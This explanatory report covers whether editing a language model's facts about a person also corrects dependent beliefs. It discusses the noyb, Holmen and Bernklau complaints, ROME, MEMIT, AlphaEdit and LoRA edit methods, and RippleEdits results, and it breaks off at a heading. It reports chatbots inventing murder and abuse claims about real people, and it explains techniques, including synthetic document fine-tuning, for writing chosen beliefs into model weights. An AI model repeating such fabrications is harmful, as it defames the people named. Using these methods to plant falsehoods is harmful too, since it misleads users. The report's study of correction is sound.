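# Whether correcting a fact about a person in a language model also corrects the beliefs that depend on it

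## What it means to correct a fact about a person in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on such models, and some of what they produce about real people is false. Developers can try to repair a false statement by changing the model itself, either by overwriting some of its internal numbers or by training it further, so that it gives the right answer the next time someone asks. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind, aimed at one fact, an edit. A correction is an edit that replaces or withdraws a false claim. (Most experiments run the other way and insert a falsehood, which is easier to track.)

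Facts about a person depend on one another. Someone born in 1971 was a child in 1980, and someone never convicted of a crime has no sentence to serve. If a correction changes only the answer it targets, the model gets that answer right but keeps the related mistakes. Researchers who study model editing have not yet established how often this happens or whether better methods can prevent it. The question also matters to people who have already asked companies to correct their records.

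### Three complaints

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a false date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. He had asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block prompts that contained his name, but this would also suppress everything else about him. The legal scholar Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, quotes OpenAI's further argument that such a block would violate the public's right to information about a public figure.

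noyb asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI disclose what data it held on Schrems, and to impose a fine. Conciliation in May 2024 led nowhere. In June OpenAI did send Schrems a reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete. The case then moved towards Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows it reaching a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running list of the group's cases, still has it as pending two years and five months after filing, which means about October 2026.

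A graver complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces ChatGPT's answer that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third. None of this had happened, but Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order the company to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) so that it would produce accurate results about him. The group also suggested a fine.

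By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the web search that OpenAI had added in the meantime. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that noyb still worried the falsehood may persist where users cannot see it. In about November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with the Irish regulator now in the lead.

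Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials around Tübingen in Germany. In 2024 he looked himself up in Copilot and found that it described him as the culprit in cases he had covered. It called him a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of widows, and gave his address and telephone number. Bernklau went to the public prosecutor, who turned him down because no real person had written the claims, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand, and the Bavarian data protection office contacted the company on his behalf. Microsoft promised to delete the false content. Bernklau says in The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) that the deletion lasted three days, after which Copilot seemed to block his name altogether, and that its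 behaviour changed daily or even hourly.

Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes the block as an output filter that Microsoft used instead of a correction, and notes that it may keep a journalist's readers and possible employers from finding his work. German television had meanwhile covered the affair, and Copilot at one point drew on that coverage. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reproduces the answer, which described Bernklau as a man whom an AI chatbot had falsely labelled a child molester. This description is true but still links his name to the crime. Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (May 2026) reports that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed.

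Schrems wanted a wrong date replaced with the right one. Holmen and Bernklau needed false claims about crimes removed, since there were no true crimes to replace them with. As far as the record shows, nobody got the model itself corrected. OpenAI offers a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but The Decoder quotes the company's warning that a request does not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's outputs.

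### Why there is no record to amend

A clerk can quickly correct a person's date of birth in a population register by changing one row, and every age the software then computes from that row will be right. A language model doesn't store the date in a row that can be changed this way.

The model's software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses a fixed sequence of arithmetic to mix in information from the other tokens, transform the result and add it to the list. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

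The numbers that govern this arithmetic are the weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. After training, they stay the same unless someone changes them. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular prompt. A model can be written as a function *f* with weights *W*, so that its answer to a question *q* is *f*(*q*; *W*). An edit replaces *W* with new weights *W′*. No part of *W* is labelled "Schrems, date of birth", and the weights that help to produce his birthday also help to produce answers about other people.

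This has led lawyers to disagree about whether a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because training converts text into abstract numerical relations and the model generates its output anew rather than retrieving it. Christakis reports the opposing argument, "If it comes out, it must be in there". That is hard to deny for a fact like Donald Trump's birth date, which appears all over the internet and so all over the training text. The two sides differ less on correcting a fact, since a birth date can be recoverable from the weights without being stored in any single place where someone could overwrite it. Christakis stresses that models have no discrete records, and doubts that a duty of accuracy designed for databases can apply to them in its usual form.

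It is also unclear how many false statements about people come from a stored falsehood. Magnussen and Böhme list several causes: training text that is wrong or out of date, people with the same name whose details get mixed up, and, for private individuals, a lack of reliable sources. Holmen's case looks like the last, since the model probably had very little information about him and made up a story around it. Bernklau's looks like a confusion of roles, and because Copilot consults web pages as it answers, the confusion may have arisen while it processed his own articles. He told The Register that when he entered the name of a judge he knew, Copilot also named the judge as the perpetrator in a case the judge had ruled on. Deleting one sentence about Bernklau would not correct the error about the judge.

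### Anna Berg, and what follows from a fact

An invented person makes it easier to say exactly what a correction should do, because real cases are messy and outsiders cannot inspect the models involved. Anna Berg is a Swedish auditor, born in 1971, who once testified as a witness in a fraud trial. Her brother was born in 1965. A language model wrongly gives her year of birth as 1961 and wrongly describes her as a convicted fraudster.

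Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Anna Berg, year of birth, 1971). The subject is who or what the fact is about, the relation is the kind of fact, and the object is its value. Correcting her birth year is a replacement, which keeps the subject and relation but changes the object from 1961 to 1971. Correcting the fraud claim is a withdrawal, which removes (Anna Berg, convicted of, fraud) without putting another crime in its place. A withdrawal is hard to specify because the right response depends on the question. The model should answer no if someone asks directly whether she was convicted, but a short biography should probably not mention convictions.

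An entailed fact is one that must be true if the edited fact and the model's other knowledge are true. For example, Berg's corrected birth year, together with her brother's, entails that she is six years younger than him, rather than four years older as the wrong year implied. If the model has no information on when her brother was born, the correction doesn't determine which of them is older, and a wrong answer to that question isn't evidence that the correction failed.

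A probable consequence is a belief that the edit makes more or less likely but does not settle. An auditor who is 65 may well have retired, while one who is 55 is probably still working. Neither conclusion is certain, but a person who learned Berg's real age would adjust their guess about whether she has retired without much thought.

Researchers call a question that requires joining two facts a two-hop question. For example, "Who is the head of state of the country of which Anna Berg is a citizen?" joins her citizenship to a fact about Sweden, the bridge, which the question doesn't name. Neither of the corrections to Berg's facts should affect that answer. In "Who was Sweden's prime minister in the year Anna Berg was born?", the bridge is her birth year, so correcting it from 1961 to 1971 should change the answer from Tage Erlander to Olof Palme.

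The spread of an edit to entailed facts and probable consequences is its propagation, which the research literature also calls the ripple effect. For Berg, full propagation would look like this:

| | Birth year: 1971 instead of 1961 | Fraud conviction: withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | Born in 1971 | No conviction for fraud |
| Entailed facts that should change | Aged 55 at the end of 2026, where the model had 65; younger than her brother; Palme in office when she was born | No sentence for fraud; no place on a list of auditors with fraud convictions |
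| Probable consequences that should shift | Probably still working; probably left school around 1990 rather than 1980 | Probably no criminal record at all; probably a safe choice as treasurer of a club |
| What should stay | Her citizenship and profession; her brother's year of birth | Her year of birth and profession; her evidence at the fraud trial; other people's convictions |

The facts in the bottom row should stay unchanged, which is easy to overlook. Berg has a true connection with fraud, just as Bernklau has one with the crimes he wrote about, so an edit that cut every link between her name and the word would delete a fact along with the falsehood. A model could also make its answers consistent by keeping Berg as the older sibling and changing her brother's birth year to 1975, but that would create a new error about him. The edit therefore has to do more than make the answers consistent.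 It has to change what depended on the mistake and leave related but independent facts alone.

### Two hypotheses about what an edit does

Suppose someone edits the model, and it now gives 1971 when asked for Berg's year of birth. Two quite different changes inside the model could explain this answer.

On the first hypothesis, the edit has changed only how the model answers one kind of question. The weights now lead it to answer "1971" to questions of a certain form ("when", "born", "Anna Berg"), but whatever produced its other answers about her is unchanged. This hypothesis predicts that the model will still give her age as 65, still make her the elder sibling, and still name Erlander as prime minister. After the withdrawal, it will deny the conviction when asked about it directly. But it may still give a number of years when asked how long she spent in prison, and it may advise a club against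 making her its treasurer, with or without mentioning fraud.

The second hypothesis is that the edit has changed the model's picture of the person, meaning something shared that its many answers about Berg draw on. This picture need not be anything like a conscious belief. If the hypothesis is right, the model should correctly answer the questions about her age, her place in the family and the prime minister, although nobody trained it on them, and the conviction should no longer affect its advice about the treasurer.

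Actual edits could fall anywhere between these two accounts. The age might change while the guess about retirement does not, or the model might get the sibling question right only when it first writes out both birth years. Both accounts also assume that the model had settled beliefs about Berg before the edit. Holmen's case gives reason to doubt that this is always true, since a model that makes up a new story each time may have no earlier beliefs to revise.

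The request noyb made for Holmen is closer to the second hypothesis than to the first. Its complaint went beyond the murder story and asked for accurate results in relation to his personal data. A model that no longer produced the story but still listed Holmen among Norwegians convicted of murder would not meet that request.

### The standard checks

Researchers who edit models usually report three measurements. The most basic, often called efficacy, is whether the model now gives the new answer to the edited question. For Berg, "In what year was Anna Berg born?" should yield 1971. Generalisation is whether the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases, such as "What is Anna Berg's birth year?", which shows that the edit is not tied to one exact wording. Specificity, or locality, is the degree to which the model's answers about unrelated facts, such as the year of Olof Palme's birth,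 stay the same after the edit.

An edit should pass all three tests, but passing them does not show that it corrected the beliefs that depend on the fact. Suppose an edit changes only the model's answer about Berg's birth year. The model gives 1971 for the original question and every rewording, and it still gives 1927 for Palme. It passes all three tests, yet it still gives Berg's age as 65 and treats her as older than her brother. The tests don't detect these errors because a paraphrase has the same answer as the original question, 1971, and the unrelated facts are chosen because the edit should not affect them. Berg's age fits neither group, so it is not tested.

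The specificity check slightly favours the patch, because an edit that changes a single answer is less likely to disturb something it should have left alone than an edit with wider effects on the model. Both hypotheses predict high scores on all three measurements, so high scores are not evidence for one over the other.

The same gap can appear with the fraud claim. A model can answer no to both "Did a court convict Anna Berg of fraud?" and "Is Anna Berg a convicted fraudster?" but still mention the prison term when asked for her life story. There is even less public evidence in Holmen's case. ChatGPT stopped giving the murder story in reply to his name, which satisfies only the efficacy check. Even that result is weak evidence about the weights, because the newer version could search the web.

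A test of propagation has to ask questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact, such as how old Berg is, whether she or her brother is older, and who was prime minister when she was born. Before the edit, the tester has to check that the model can give the brother's year of birth and compare two dates correctly. Otherwise, a wrong answer after the edit could come from a missing fact or a faulty comparison. When a consequence is only probable, no single answer is right, so the tester has to look for a change in how often the model gives one answer rather than another, across many questions and many people like Berg.

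## How an edit is written into a model

Researchers edit models in two main ways. Locate-and-edit methods pick out the weights thought to hold a fact and overwrite them using a formula. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on text that states the new fact. Both adjust the weights until the model scores well on a stated objective, so the result depends partly on what that objective measures.

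### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. Locate-and-edit methods change this second matrix, which this report calls *W*.

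The key, *k*, is the list of numbers that goes into *W*, and the value, *v* = *Wk*, is the list that comes out. The layer adds the value to the token's hidden state. At the last token of "Anna Berg", the key represents her name as the model has processed it so far, and the value contains the information this layer retrieves about her. Attention in later layers copies that information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to produce an answer.

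The idea that a matrix can work as a memory dates from the early 1970s. Given a set of keys and their values, one can choose a matrix *W* so that multiplying it by any key *k* in the set gives a result close to that key's value. But all the pairs are stored in the same entries of *W*, so changing *W* for one key can alter the output for others.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an experiment they called causal tracing to find which hidden states a model's factual answers depend on. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in three ways. In the clean run, the model answered normally ("Seattle") and they saved all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model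 from giving the right answer. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue. If the right answer became likely again, that hidden state carried information the answer depended on.

Across 1,000 facts that the model normally got right, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Some recovery at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model produces its answer there, but the recovery at the name, in the first half of the network, was a new finding. Most of it came from the feed-forward parts. Restoring their outputs over ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and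 colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

This holds on average but not for every name. The model relied on the word "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", when it placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. "Madame" was the decisive word when it gave the place where Madame de Montesson died.

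In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where tracing locates a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then inserted a false answer for each fact at various layers. They used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues had based on their own tracing results. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. More than 96% of edits succeeded at every layer they tried except the last.

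Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts by making the true answer less likely, which is the closest of their tests to withdrawing a fact. Tracing was little help there either. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, an edit can succeed without removing the old fact. The model might give Anna Berg's new birth year when asked for it, while the weights that produced 1961 remain and still affect other answers. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, are small by current standards.

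According to *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generally choose a range of layers once for each model architecture and reuse it, instead of tracing each fact.

### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes *W* in one middle layer, using a key *k*∗ for the subject and a value *v*∗ for the new fact.

To find *k*∗, the editor puts the name after 50 short random openings, records the key at the last token of the name each time, and averages the results. Words after the name can't affect this key because the model processes text from left to right, so "Anna Berg was born in" and "Anna Berg lives in" give the same key at "Berg".

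The search for *v*∗ adjusts a value in small steps to make the model continue "Anna Berg was born in the year" with "1971". It also penalises any value that changes how the model continues "Anna Berg is a", so that the model doesn't start treating her as a different kind of thing. This penalty could backfire in a withdrawal. If the unedited model tends to continue "Anna Berg is a" with "convicted fraudster", the penalty favours keeping that answer.

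Suppose the columns of a matrix *K* are the keys already stored in the layer, and the columns of *V* their values. Let *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. *C* describes which directions the stored keys tend to point in. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from Wikipedia text. ROME computes a new matrix *W′* that minimizes ‖*W′K* − *V*‖², the total squared error on the old pairs, while satisfying *W′k*∗ = *v*∗ exactly.

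The solution takes a few lines. If training left *W* as the best fit to the old pairs, then *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. Adding the exact requirement brings in an unknown column vector *Λ* (a Lagrange multiplier):

*W′C* = *VK*ᵀ + *Λk*∗ᵀ

Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves (*W′* − *W*)*C* = *Λk*∗ᵀ. Since *C* is symmetric, this gives

*W′* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

where *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*. Multiplying both sides by *k*∗ and setting *W′k*∗ equal to *v*∗ determines *Λ*, and the full update is

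*W′* = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The factor *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the difference between the target value and the layer's current output for *k*∗. The factor (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ determines which keys the change affects, and *C*⁻¹ reduces the effect along directions that many stored keys share. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited layer outputs exactly *v*∗ for *k*∗.

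For any other key *k*, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by

*p* = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* to explain why edits damage unrelated facts. The coefficient also shows how far a correction can spread within the edited layer.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that before the edit each key's value is the key itself. Let *k*∗ = (1, 0) be the key for "Anna Berg" and *v*∗ = (1, 1) the value that makes the model answer 1971. The gap is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the denominator is 1, and the update adds 1 to the lower left entry of *W*. The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

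| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg": (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| A near-alias, such as "Ms Anna Berg": (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 1.0) | 0.9 |
| A distant description, such as "the auditor who testified": (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.1 |

The alias receives nine tenths of the correction and the description one tenth, although both refer to the same woman. The formula has no term for who a phrase refers to or what follows from a fact. How much of a correction reaches another key depends only on how closely that key resembles the edited one, as measured through *C*.

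An edit to one person can also affect another whose key is similar. Hu and colleagues calculated *p* for pairs of subjects in several models and found values above 0.95 in the first layer for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In GPT-J the value was 1.00. If someone edits that layer so that the model gives Mayakovsky's native language as French, it gives Bukovsky's as French too. Editors normally work in later layers, where the overlaps differ. Hu and colleagues also found that larger models keep their keys more separate, which makes an edit less likely to affect unrelated people. By the same formula, a correction should also be less likely to take effect when a prompt describes the right person instead of naming them.

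Many entailed questions do contain the name. "How old is Anna Berg?" produces nearly the edited key, so the layer returns nearly the new value. The model will then give the right age only if later layers can work out 55 from that value. They might be able to if *v*∗ represents being born in 1971 the way the model represents other people's birth years, but might not if *v*∗ merely makes the token "1971" more likely. The search for *v*∗ can return either kind of value, because it checks only the answer to the birth-year prompt and the continuation of "Anna Berg is a", not her age.

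An edit also covers a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Likewise, an edit at Berg's name would not add her to the model's answer when someone asks for Swedish auditors born in 1971.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts in a method called MEMIT. With many new pairs MEMIT no longer insists that each comes out exactly right. It minimises the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on the new ones, and the solution is

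*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *Δ* is the change to *W*, the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, the columns of *R* are the gaps between the wanted and current values, and *C*₀ is *C* multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-component example, with *C*₀ as the identity, MEMIT would move the value for "Anna Berg" only to (1, 0.5), halfway to its target. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances it against the old ones.

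MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's name. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing more layers doesn't add facts to the edit. If a batch contains Berg's birth year, MEMIT counts the error on that year, but it counts the error on her age only if the editor lists her age as a separate edit.

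An edit that ties a fact to a name in this way may be meant to teach "Anna Berg was born in 1971", but it can equally well teach "whenever Anna Berg comes up, answer 1971". Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They asked MEMIT-edited models about a different relation of the edited subject, where the new object was wrong. The models still gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. When they asked about the same relation for a different subject, the figure was 18% to 21%.

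AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component. It then projects the change onto those directions, which removes every part of the change that would affect the protected keys. If *P* is the projection and *K*₀ holds the protected keys, then *ΔPK*₀ = 0, and the layer returns the same values for them as before. The remaining terms of the objective favor storing the new pairs, keeping the overall change small, and preserving earlier edits.

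In practice the protection is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its measured use (an eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ) is at most 0.01. The protection also doesn't distinguish facts that should stay the same from facts that should change with the correction. If the distant description (0.1, 0.9) were among the protected keys in the worked example, AlphaEdit would hold its value at (0.1, 0.9), and any wrong birth year the model derived from that value would remain.

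Later work has refined these methods but kept their aim. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes from the key whatever many subjects share, so that less of the change reaches other subjects. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the family of methods as one objective with two terms, the error on the new pairs and the error on the preserved ones. An extreme weight on the first term gives ROME, and one on the second gives AlphaEdit. The paper focuses on edits that arrive one after another, as complaints from individuals would. In its tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 successive edits, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked. It derives an update that gives the batch result one edit at a time. Neither term of the objective covers facts that ought to change because another fact has changed.

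### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning does not require a theory of where the model stores facts. The editor writes the correction as text, such as "Anna Berg was born in 1971", and continues training the model on it. For a prompt *π* and the desired answer *o*, the loss is −log *p*(*o* | *π*), which falls towards zero as the probability of the answer rises towards 1. This training can change any of the model's weights.

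A model fine-tuned on a single sentence learns little beyond that sentence. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), fine-tuning one layer changed the model's answer on the trained statement, but the model did badly on paraphrases of it. Editors therefore add other wordings, such as "Anna Berg's birth year is 1971". *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds up the loss over three sets of prompts: the requested edits, the same prompts with random words in front, and facts that should stay as they are. *KLOD* (2026) adds a different safeguard, because raising the probability of one answer can needlessly change the probabilities of all the others relative to each other.

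Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a frozen matrix *W*₀, the model uses *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical size for each dimension of *W*₀ and uses an inner width (the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*) of 8. *B* and *A* together then have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in *W*₀. ROME's change has an inner width of only 1 and is computed with a formula, whereas LoRA learns *B* and *A* by training.

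LoRA restricts the form of the weight update but does not change the loss. If the training text states Berg's birth year in twenty wordings, the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to 1971 in those twenty contexts, and a wrong age does not raise it. An editor could add "Anna Berg is 55" to the text, but her age would then be another edited fact, and the loss would still not cover anything else that follows from her birth year. Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this approach much further by training on thousands of machine-generated documents written as if the new fact were true.

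### What the objectives leave undecided

The standard checks don't distinguish a model that has changed only its answer about Berg's birth year from one that has also updated her age. The parts of each objective that cover the new fact and the protected facts also score the two models the same. The terms that reward a small change might even give a better score to the model that still gives her age as 65, if keeping that answer requires changing the weights less.

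Ye and colleagues make the point more generally: an edit request specifies the model's behaviour only on the text it contains. Many models fit that text equally well but can give different answers to any question outside it. The model the editor ends up with depends on the model before the edit and on incidental features of the method, such as which layer it changes or how long it trains.

A correction may still propagate even though the objective doesn't require it. The rest of the model might use the new birth year as it uses other birth years, and Ye and colleagues report that recent chat models often combined an edited fact with other knowledge in ordinary conversation. But we can't tell from the formulas whether the edited model will give Berg's age as 55 or 65.

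## The view that an edit changes one answer and little else

Suppose that after an edit, a model gives 1971 as Anna Berg's year of birth however the question is worded. On the most sceptical view, the edit has achieved little else. The new answer is tied to her name, and whatever the model works out by other routes stays the same or gets worse. The editing formulas give some reason to expect this, since nothing in them rewards a corrected age, and the change affects other prompts only to the extent that their keys resemble hers. The main support, though, comes from two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), published within a few months of each other in 2023, that test edited models on the consequences of an edit.

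### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called RippleEdits. A single edit can affect a very large number of other facts. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. RippleEdits therefore covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object, and sorts them under six criteria. The paper illustrates the criteria with a made-up edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

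| Criterion | What it tests | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule, here that siblinghood runs both ways | Carminowe has a sibling called Prince |
| Compositionality I | Joining the new fact to a fact about its object | Prince has a sibling with Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Reaching the subject by way of something else | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Carminowe |
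| Subject aliasing | The subject under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has a sibling called Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is who she was before |

Both compositionality tests use two-hop questions, but only one includes the name used in the edit, and this difference matters a great deal. "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" names Prince, as the edit did. To answer "Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", the model must identify Prince as the label's founder before it can use the edited fact.

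Even in this example, it isn't obvious what should change. One of the benchmark's rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. Applying that rule to Prince's new sibling would change Prince's mother, yet Cohen and colleagues give Prince's mother as their example of a fact that should stay the same. Someone who believed the edit would have to revise their belief about one of the two men's mothers, but the edit doesn't determine which.

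The facts come from Wikidata, a free database of subject–relation–object triples. The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the paper's statistics add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts, entered or modified in Wikidata after July 2022, which the older models could not have learned in training. Another 1,000 concern randomly chosen subjects, from the obscure to the well known, and the last 1,000 concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. The edits in the last two groups are false. A program replaced the true object with one from another fact with the same relation, so that one edit, for example, names Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina as Bill Gates's wife.

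Cohen and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each of 54 relations, along with rules for the other relations that depend on it. For example, changing a person's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A program used the templates and rules to generate roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand and found that all of them made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

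Two filters keep the test fair to the editing methods. The testers count an edit only if the model gives the new object when asked for the edited fact, and they count a test question only if the model had the relevant knowledge before the edit. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for instance, they check that the model can name the new mother's children. For GPT-J, only about a third of the questions on recent facts and random subjects passed this second filter, compared with 76% of those on popular subjects.

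### What the 2023 methods scored

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a small second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a targeted change of the weights. The models had between 1.5 and 20 billion weights. An answer counted as right if any name for the correct object appeared in the first 20 tokens. Even under this lenient rule, average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. These models are now old and small, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern behind them has held up better.

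Models that accepted a new fact under one name usually accepted it under an alias too, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. But they got most of the fact's consequences wrong. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalisation and just under 38% on each of the two kinds of compositionality, and MEMIT scored close to ROME on all three. MEND did better on logical generalisation, at 39.1%, but scored only 17.0% and 13.6% on compositionality.

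Results varied greatly with how well known the subject was. ROME on GPT-J reached 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts are tied to them. The filter may also have contributed. If GPT-J knew the background to only a third of the questions about random subjects, the questions that remained may have been the easy ones. Either way, it would be rash to apply the 5.5% to a private person like Berg or to be reassured by the 53.8%.

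Two results fit the sceptical view less well. ROME's average rose with model size, which suggests that some of the failure comes from weak models rather than from editing itself. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and 29 on another, so the models could draw at least some of the required inferences.

### The failures were mostly new mistakes

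If an edit changed only one answer, every failure would be of the same kind, with the model still giving the answer it gave before the edit. Asked for Berg's age, for example, it would still give 65. Cohen and colleagues checked for this by sorting 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models into three kinds.

| Model | Old answer | No answer ("unknown", "a mystery") | Wrong object or unrelated text |
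|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

In about three quarters of the failures, the model no longer gave the old answer but did not give the right one either. That share is probably a little too high for failed propagation alone. The sample seems to come from all six criteria, and under relation specificity the old answer is the right one, so a failure there can never count in the first column. But those failures show that edits also changed unrelated answers. On GPT-2 XL, the three methods averaged only 34% to 39% on relation specificity, which covers facts about the subject that the model knew before the edit and that were unrelated to it.

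The sceptical view is right that these edits got little right beyond the edited answer, but wrong if it means that they left everything else unchanged. The other changes matter to a person who has complained about a false claim. If a model responds "unknown" when asked how long Berg spent in prison after the fraud claim is withdrawn, it no longer gives a false number, though its answer still implies that there was a sentence. If it makes up a different crime instead, the edit has made things worse.

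Newer methods can also change more than the intended answer. *MetaKE* (2026) includes a case study in which several editing methods were used to change the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen, a Finnish runner, to Bulgarian. With AlphaEdit and two related methods, the continuations often mentioned Bulgaria but sometimes drifted into political accusations or stories of imprisonment, although the edit had nothing to do with crime. This is a single example, chosen to demonstrate the advantages of a rival method, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

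### MQuAKE

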